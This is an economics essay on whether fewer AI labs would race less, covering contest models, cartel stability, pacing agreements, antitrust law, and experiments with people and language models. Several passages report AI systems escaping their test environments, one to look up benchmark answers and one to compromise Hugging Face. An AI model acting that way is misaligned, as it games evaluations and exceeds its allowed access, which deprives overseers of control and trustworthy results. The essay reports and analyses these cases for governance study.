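Economists call two firms' choices strategic substitutes if one firm's restraint leads the other to do more, and strategic complements if it leads the other to hold back too. Airlines' choices of how many flights to run at a congested airport are substitutes, because a shorter queue makes an extra flight more profitable, while firms' choices in a race can be either.

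How a lab responds when its rival slows down can depend on which of them is ahead. In a hypothetical contest, each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the leader puts in three units and the follower one, the follower has a 25 percent chance, and adding a tenth of a unit would raise that by 1.8 percentage points. If the leader cuts its effort to two units, the same addition would raise the follower's chance by 2.2 points, so the follower has more reason to speed up.

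The follower's restraint has the opposite effect on the leader. With the leader back at three units, an extra tenth of a unit would raise its chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points. If the follower cuts its effort in half, that gain falls to 0.4 points, so the leader has less reason to add effort. For two evenly matched labs, a small cut by one barely changes the other's incentive. Considering only the prize, the leader is therefore in the worst position to encourage restraint by example.

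Other forces lead rivals to match a leader's restraint. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a rival responds to a binding safety commitment by becoming more careful, because a safer race is worth staying in. The rival must have a future worth protecting, and a lab with one twentieth of the market and little prospect of winning may not. A follower that depends on copying also slows down when the leader does, and a follower that waits to see whether the leader's release goes wrong has to wait longer.

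A leader's restraint is thus most likely to spread to followers who copy the leader, or to near-equals who hurry mainly because they fear a catastrophe or losing their position, and who would fear these less if everyone slowed. Rivals are most likely to expand when the leader's restraint leaves paying customers unserved, or when it suddenly gives a chance to win to a follower that could reach the frontier alone.

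The leading labs have shown some willingness to match each other's disclosures. After OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how its models had improved during training, Kaplan published Anthropic's in return. Disclosure is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated on pace, which makes restraint depend on what rivals do.

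### Moonshot leaves out the hacking data

Small competitors don't always behave like fringe firms, which assume that their own models make no difference to what freely available models can do. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

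On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The company gave up 9.5 percentage points of a possible 57-point gain over K3, or about a sixth.

DeepSeek, another open-weight developer, had already filled half of the gap. Its V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker could get more help from that model than from Moonshot's. If the better of the two scores measures what such an attacker can do, Moonshot's restraint lowered the attacker's capability by 4.8 points instead of 9.5. This is equivalent to an offset rate of about 0.5, although DeepSeek was not responding to Moonshot. The measure is crude because a few percentage points on a test may correspond to many real attacks or few.

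Moonshot had its own reasons to be careful. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the company was already in dispute with the White House. The cuts also seem to have lost Moonshot little business, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A follower can more easily hold back a skill that few customers pay for, so the cuts are weak evidence that Moonshot would also delay a better coding model.

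Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk. A delay helps only until the release, whereas a model that has learned less about attacks stays less capable of carrying them out after people download it. Someone could train it further to restore the skill, but that takes more work and knowledge than getting around a refusal.

### Using another lab's care

Followers benefit from a leader's caution without paying for it. Suppose the lab worth $500 billion in the earlier example spends $2 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. A follower worth $50 billion would gain $500 million from this, even if it took no care itself. The software repairs that followed the restricted release of Mythos protect Z.ai's customers as well as Anthropic's. The follower may then add risk by serving customers the leader turned away, and most of the expected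 loss from that risk falls on others.

The follower may also adopt the leader's methods, which can reduce risk by more than the follower adds. Suppose a leader forgoes one point of risk and a follower adds back 0.8 points. The follower's project already posed two points of risk, and a monitoring technique the leader publishes removes a quarter of that, or 0.5 points. The net addition is then 0.3 points, so publishing the technique cuts the offset rate from 0.8 to 0.3. This works best for methods that are cheap and don't make a product worse. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had safeguards, so the company knew of the idea, but the safeguards were too weak to stop simple attacks.

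Followers also give leaders a reason to say less about safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If the details would have helped a follower catch up, removing them kept the offset rate down. But other labs and the public lost evidence they could have used to judge the danger for themselves.

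## Whether a few labs can agree to slow down

Labs that would never slow down alone might do so together. If an agreement is easier to keep among a few labs than among many, concentration could reduce racing even when no lab bears much of the damage it causes. Each lab only has to believe that its rivals will keep the agreement as long as it does, and will speed up again if it cheats. The labs can't count on a court to enforce the agreement, because American law may treat it as illegal, so they have to rely on their own threats to speed up again.

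### The threat that holds a cartel together

Economists have long studied this problem in cartels. Suppose five equal firms can each earn $2 billion a year, $10 billion in total, by keeping prices high. One firm could cut its price slightly and take the whole $10 billion for a year. The others would then cut their own prices for good, and no firm would make a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), which is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. A period here is the time that rivals need to notice a breach and respond. Take the industry's total profit per period as 1. An honest firm's profits are then worth (1/*N*)/(1 − δ), while a cheat gets 1 and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if

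δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement, and five need at least 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the $2 billion a year that each of the five firms earns is worth $10 billion today, the same as the gain from cheating. With more firms, each loses less if the agreement breaks down and can take more from the others by cheating.

In a stable industry, even a large group can meet this condition. If firms discount the future by 5 percent a year and need a year to respond to a breach, the discount factor is about 0.95, which is enough for 20 firms. The number of firms matters more when they doubt there will be a next period. A lab that sees a 40 percent chance of the race ending before its rivals can respond has a discount factor of at most 0.6. That could sustain a pact between two labs but not among three, which would need about 0.67.

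The condition also assumes that rivals can take away a cheat's profits after one period. In an AI race, one breach might decide the contest. Suppose a lab that cheats has a probability *q* of winning outright and keeping the whole market forever, and otherwise earns nothing after the first period. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/*N*)/(1 − *q*).

| Labs | Discount factor needed if cheating can't win the race | Discount factor needed if cheating has a 10% chance of winning it | Chance of winning at which no pact can hold |
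|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.90 | No pact holds | 10% |

An agreement to slow down is easier to keep with fewer labs, but even two patient labs can't keep one if cheating gives either of them a 50% chance of winning permanently.

If a lab broke the pact, the renewed race could also end in catastrophe. In the textbook case, this risk wouldn't deter a lab from cheating, because it expects to earn nothing after the first period anyway. But it might deter the other labs from punishing the cheat by racing again. A price war costs a cartel money, but a renewed race would expose every lab to the danger the pact was meant to avoid. A lab thinking of cheating may therefore doubt that its rivals would retaliate.

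### Two labs and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when such a threat is believable. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see what the other is doing. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed.

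There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any time. A model above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, even if development pauses. Firms that "pace" advance only as fast as the threshold rises, while firms that race keep moving further above it.

Three quantities determine what the firms do. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the two firms race instead of pacing together, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever a firm is above the threshold. Racing together is then better for both firms if

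λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β),

and no pact to pace permanently can last.

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress continues to eat into its profit. It will do this only if

λ > (1 − *g*)α.

Above that level of danger, permanent racing can't be an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by dropping back to the safe pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are possible.

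This invented example shows how rivalry affects whether labs can agree to slow down. Safety progresses at half of full speed, labs discount the future by 15 percent a year, and profits grow by about 10 percent a year if both labs race.

| | Mild rivalry (α = 0.4, β = 0.3) | Fierce rivalry (α = 1.6, β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own year at full speed multiplies its profit by | 1.5 | 5 |
| Its rival's year at full speed multiplies its profit by | 0.74 | 0.22 |
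| No lasting pact if the yearly hazard is below | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Racing and pacing both possible | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| No permanent racing if the hazard is above | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A hazard of 0.05 means about a 5 percent chance of disaster each year, and a hazard of 0.8 means about a 55 percent chance. Fierce rivalry widens the range in which the labs could agree to slow down but might race anyway.

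Within that range, each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a hazard of 0.1 and fierce rivalry, each lab is worth ten times its current annual profit if both pace forever, and 6.7 times if both race. A lab that paced forever while its rival raced would be worth about one year's profit. It would also face the same danger as if it had raced, because its rival would be above the threshold.

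A lab that slows down alone can lose much less if it has a lead and slows only for a while. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader waits at the threshold until a rival that never slows down has caught up, and then resumes racing. It ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. A modest concern for the public could outweigh that loss.

In the middle range, a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too, so the threat to race forever after a breach is credible. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. Firms need less patience here than in the textbook case because they see a breach and respond at once, so the firm that cheats gains no lead.

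Even a perfectly enforced pact would not make the labs account for harm to the public. If the hazard in the example were 0.04, both labs would prefer to race whether a disaster would harm no outsiders or kill a million of them.

Waiting too long can also make a pact impossible. With a hazard of 0.1, two evenly matched labs in the example would pause together for up to 3.2 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer than that, they would rather race, because a long pause would hold back their profits while leaving them exposed to the danger. Faster safety research makes agreement easier. If safety progressed at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the hazard above which the labs prefer pacing would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

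### Cheating that rivals can't see

Labs often have private models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a version in which each firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. Its rival will race too once it finds out, but by then it can't catch up.

With a hazard of 0.1, the pact in the example survives a lag of up to 40 months under mild rivalry, but only a lag of less than seven months under fierce rivalry, because a small lead is then worth much more. A higher hazard makes hidden progress less of a problem. Doubling the hazard to 0.2 raises the limit under fierce rivalry to about 17 months, and above the upper cut-off of 0.8 the pact can survive any lag.

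Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from letting outsiders watch their internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from METR. If an evaluator reported every month, a lab could build at most a month's hidden lead. The labs would have to trust the evaluator to see everything that mattered, including research that could speed up later models.

More labs also mean more chances for a mistaken accusation. Suppose an evaluator has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting any given lab for cheating. The chance of at least one false report in a year would be about 10 percent with two labs and 23 percent with five. If the labs had threatened to race forever after any breach, one error would end the pact. A milder threat, such as racing for six months, would make the pact more likely to survive an error but would deter cheating less.

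The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how much harder an agreement among five would be. Neither firm can win the race outright in the model, which makes cheating less tempting than it might be for a lab close to a decisive breakthrough.

### What the labs agreed to in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and the signatories didn't promise to slow down.

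*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 people who signed the statement on the first day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Only 18 worked elsewhere, some of them at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, so very few, if any, came from xAI or the Chinese labs. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

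On July 29, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

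These statements are weak evidence that the labs would keep a pact. A lab that prefers pacing together to racing together has reason to support a joint slowdown, but it also has reason to keep racing until the others agree to one. OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In early September, it released GPT-6 Astra, a major advance. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

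In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state lawmakers called on all frontier labs to negotiate and establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. This proposal is closer to what the theory requires. The lawmakers said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

The White House Accord followed on September 29, signed by President Trump and leaders of the five American frontier labs and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

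- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

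The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the commitments Mascellino describes limits how fast a lab may develop AI, and Gan's model implies that each lab would still gain by speeding up.

The auditing could reduce the risk from each lab at a given speed, but it would do little to sustain an agreement to slow down. Each lab's auditors check its safety controls and report to its own board, so rivals wouldn't learn from them whether the lab was speeding up. The labs might be able to use the regular meetings to negotiate ways to check each other's speed.

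The Accord also has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord's text allows for later laws or regulations, which could add enforcement.

Chinese developers are outside the Accord, and The Star reports that Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). If American labs agreed to slow down, developers outside the agreement could therefore catch up.

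### Joint testing and joint pauses under antitrust law

If the labs agreed to slow down, they could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing or dividing up a market, as illegal "per se", without weighing any possible benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

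Joint safety research has a good chance of getting the more lenient test, the rule of reason. Labs might test each other's models, exchange alignment methods or tell each other about accidents. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, including experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It also limits damages to the actual loss, rather than the usual triple. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify.

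Labs already collaborate to some extent. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran a joint evaluation, but only of models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept the two labs from including unreleased models. Those are the models labs would most need to check under a pacing agreement.

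A joint pause is legally riskier because it limits what the labs produce. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would notify the other labs, and all of them would pause work on similar models until they had adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a standard example of what the Sherman Act forbids. The research act wouldn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict output.

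A lab that slows down on its own faces less antitrust risk, since Section 1 applies only to agreements. Felstead illustrates the difference with OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, which might turn the arrangement into an agreement to restrict output.

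This distinction matters for Fudenberg and Koh's result because the firms in it sign no agreement. Each watches its rival and slows down or speeds up in response. Labs that did the same would probably run less legal risk than labs with a written pact, although a public offer to slow down if others did could look like an invitation to collude. Without a pact, labs would also find it harder to agree on a pace or on how to verify it.

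Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Congress could amend the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk. The exception could apply only to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, and the process would be transparent, reviewable and limited in time.
- Congress could create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI risks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already has one for information about cyber threats.
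- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for safety research.
- Labs could ask the Department of Justice to review a particular proposal in advance.

Only the amendment to the research act would directly protect a joint pause. An exemption for sharing information would let labs warn each other about a dangerous capability, but not agree to stop work on it. The labs would learn what the government intended to do from guidelines and advance reviews, but customers could still sue. Even if an exemption permitted a pact, the labs would still need a way to detect and punish cheating.

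### A safety pact that also raises profits

Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of safety pacts, which can look the same as cartels. Both limit output, and both need a way to catch and punish members that break the limit. Suppose two labs each plan to spend $20 billion on a new model, mostly to take customers from each other, and the two models would bring in a combined $25 billion of extra revenue. If the labs agreed not to build them, they would save $40 billion and give up $25 billion. The labs would gain $15 billion and their customers would lose the better models, even if those models were perfectly safe.

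The profit motive can also help a pact hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the labs prefer pacing at any hazard above (1 − *g*)(α − β). If nearly all the profit from racing comes at the rival's expense, α − β is close to zero, and the labs prefer to pace even when there is hardly any danger. In the example, if racing together raised profits by only 1 percent a year instead of 10 percent, the labs would prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.005. A regulator that removed every commercial benefit from a safety pact would also remove some of the labs' reason to keep it.

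The pact could also protect its members from new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Suppose a safety standard required a $50 million audit. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million a year. The standard could keep the start-up out of the market even though it might be too small to pose much risk.

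The terms of a pact can make collusion easier to spot. A pause that covers only the training of models above a certain capability leaves the labs free to compete on price and to sell the models they already have. A pact that also limited discounts or divided up customers would be hard to defend on safety grounds. If an outside evaluator decides when the danger has passed and the pause can end, the labs can't prolong it merely because it is profitable.

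An outside evaluator could also limit what the labs learn about each other. To check that a rival is keeping to the agreed pace, a lab might want to see the rival's training runs and planned release dates, but competitors could use the same information to coordinate prices and product launches. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* treats the exchange of such sensitive information as an antitrust concern in its own right. An evaluator could inspect this information at each lab and tell the others only whether that lab was keeping to the agreed pace.

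## Evidence on competition and risk-taking, in AI and elsewhere

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the number of AI labs on how much they spend on safety or how carefully they test their models. The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 describe competition as a pressure on developers to cut corners, but neither estimates how much that pressure would ease with fewer developers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) write in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that "direct empirical evidence remains limited" even on the broader question of whether racing makes developers less careful. The available evidence comes from people and language models playing a simplified race, the conduct of a few labs, and other industries.

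### Why AI is hard to study

Economists studying whether hub airlines cause less delay could compare more than 200 airports. The leading AI labs, by contrast, sell to many of the same customers, so at any given time they all face much the same competition. Researchers can do little more than compare the industry across years.

Those years differ in more than the number of labs. Suppose that each extra rival makes a lab cut a week from its safety testing, and that each new generation of models needs two more weeks because it could do more damage. A lab with one rival tests its model for eight weeks. Three generations later it has four rivals, and it tests for 8 − 3 + 6 = 11 weeks. A researcher who compared the two dates would conclude that competition had made the lab more careful, although it had shortened testing by three weeks. The opposite error is also possible, because automated tests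 might take fewer weeks without being any less thorough.

Changes in competition are hard to separate from changes in capability, because the spread of better methods drives both. When sixteen labs surpassed the original GPT-4, each gained rivals and a more powerful model at about the same time. A sudden merger between two leading labs would help, but it would still be only one case.

Safety effort is also hard to observe because labs choose which test results to release and don't publish full safety budgets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal vulnerabilities or stress tests that point to weak safeguards. A lab that publishes little may therefore have found either few problems or many.

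*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust counts of published warnings. In the model, a lab that discovers a dangerous capability can warn the people who would have to defend against it, but the warning also gives a rival some indication of how advanced the lab is. The rival may then make its next research investment sooner. This hurts an advanced lab more than a less advanced one, so advanced labs withhold warnings more often. Counting warnings would therefore undercount dangerous discoveries most at the labs nearest the frontier. Paying labs to report would produce more warnings, but each one would be more likely to make a rival speed up.

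The lack of data affects the theory too, and is why Gan had to assume how strongly the market rewards a lead.

### A race between paid players

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han paid pairs of people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

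Choosing Unsafe also earned more points within each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

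Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The prize gives each player a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a cap of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. But if both chose Unsafe in every round, they would tie again and expect only 7 points each.

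Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that they chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds on average.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a cap of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent. They also predicted that a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often the player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Average Unsafe play under the two caps differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Players with a 10 percent cap chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results and recruited it in later months, so players weren't randomly assigned to it.

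Players seem to have responded more to the state of the race. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent.

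The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than these results justify. The published coefficients imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In another regression, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, neither the rival's last move nor the player's position was statistically significant at the usual threshold, though both came close. Fernández Domingos and Han present these findings as exploratory.

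The experiment is better evidence about racing than about concentration, because every race had two players and we can't tell from it whether five would have behaved differently. Players who took risks also endangered only themselves, whereas a lab that hurries may endanger every lab. Raising the cap from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect, which may count against the idea that firms with more to lose take more care. But the £2 prize was small, and players may not have worked out what the higher cap meant for them.

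Games like this can show whether people respond to an incentive that researchers vary at random, but not how strongly a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake would respond.

Researchers could still test the airport argument more directly by dividing a fixed pot among either two or five players and letting any player's Unsafe choices put the whole pot at risk. Each player would have a half or a fifth of the pot to lose, while the private gain from one Unsafe round would stay the same. If people behave like the airlines in Brueckner's model, players in groups of five would choose Unsafe more often, even without a prize for finishing first. Adding that prize in some of the groups would show how much the contest changes players' choices.

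### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race, first in pairs and then in groups of three to five companies. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose Unsafe across 180 races in the larger groups.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. The choice of model and the prompt both mattered far more than the number of rivals. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way.

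Even the small differences between group sizes may have nothing to do with competition, because the payoffs also changed. If every company chose Safe, each earned a third of a point per round in a group of three but lost a fifth of a point in a group of five. The prompts also became longer. Pham and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a measure of the effect of group size.

The models may not have tracked the game well either. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

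The language model results show one reason the human results are hard to interpret. With no personality in its prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, a pattern that resembles fear of falling behind. With a moderately risk-taking personality, the pattern reversed, to 41 percent when leading and 33 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because choosing Unsafe moves a company ahead, so the leaders are often the players who were reckless to begin with. The same could be true of people and of labs, so a leading lab's risk-taking may be a cause of its lead rather than a result of it.

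### What the labs have done

Real labs have much more at stake than paid players, but their decisions are harder to interpret. Anthropic has given one of the clearest explanations of why a lab won't slow down alone. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did, and to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

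Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the argument that followers fill the gap a leader leaves. Anthropic thought a pause by one lab could even leave the world less safe, which corresponds to an offset rate above 1.

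Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is weaker than a commitment.

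This episode contradicts the claim that a large lab bears enough of the risk to slow down regardless of its rivals. Anthropic could lose its whole business in a catastrophe, yet it would not promise to pause while others continued. But the episode supports the idea that a lab with no close rival would take more care, because Anthropic promises to use a clear lead for safety. A merger might create such a lead or eliminate one by creating a stronger rival.

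Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also wrote that the situation it feared, one developer pausing alone while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The change shows what a large lab was willing to promise, which may differ from what it would do in an emergency.

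OpenAI reacted more visibly to a rival. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal and other outlets reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11. Google had reportedly declared its own code red three years earlier, after ChatGPT launched.

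The code red shows that one of the largest labs hurries when a rival pulls ahead, as Gan's contest model implies. It doesn't show whether OpenAI became less careful. The reports described staff moving to ChatGPT from other products, not from safety work, and a faster or more reliable chatbot isn't necessarily more dangerous.

In 2026 OpenAI slowed down several times after finding dangers in its own work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7 the company announced it would slow development of a model called Astra until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had partially paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and that its largest planned training runs of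 one kind were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the new safeguards as costly and a cause of delays to the company's research.

OpenAI began a broader pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet.

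The September pause is the best evidence from the industry for the claim that large labs restrain themselves. OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to stop, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". In Gan's main numbers, a month's delay costs one of three equal labs 2.75 percent of its value, so an 11-day pause would cost roughly 1 percent, or $5 billion for a lab worth $500 billion. A lab that cared only about its own value would pay this if the pause lowered its risk of ruin by about one percentage point. The actual cost was probably lower, because a lab can continue other research while it isn't training its largest models.

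OpenAI may also have had reasons to pause that had little to do with a shared catastrophe. A model that escapes its test environment can damage the lab's own systems and expose it to lawsuits, which a small lab would fear too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Chips were also scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to preserve capacity. If pausing training freed chips for paying customers, it would have cost OpenAI less than it seemed.

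Accepting an 11-day delay also doesn't mean OpenAI would accept one of many months. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on shared limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argued, Constantin reports, that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. They were not asking for fewer competitors, and the same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

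OpenAI and Anthropic were both among the leading labs throughout these episodes, so their conduct can't show whether either would have been less careful with a smaller market share.

### Banks with more or less to lose

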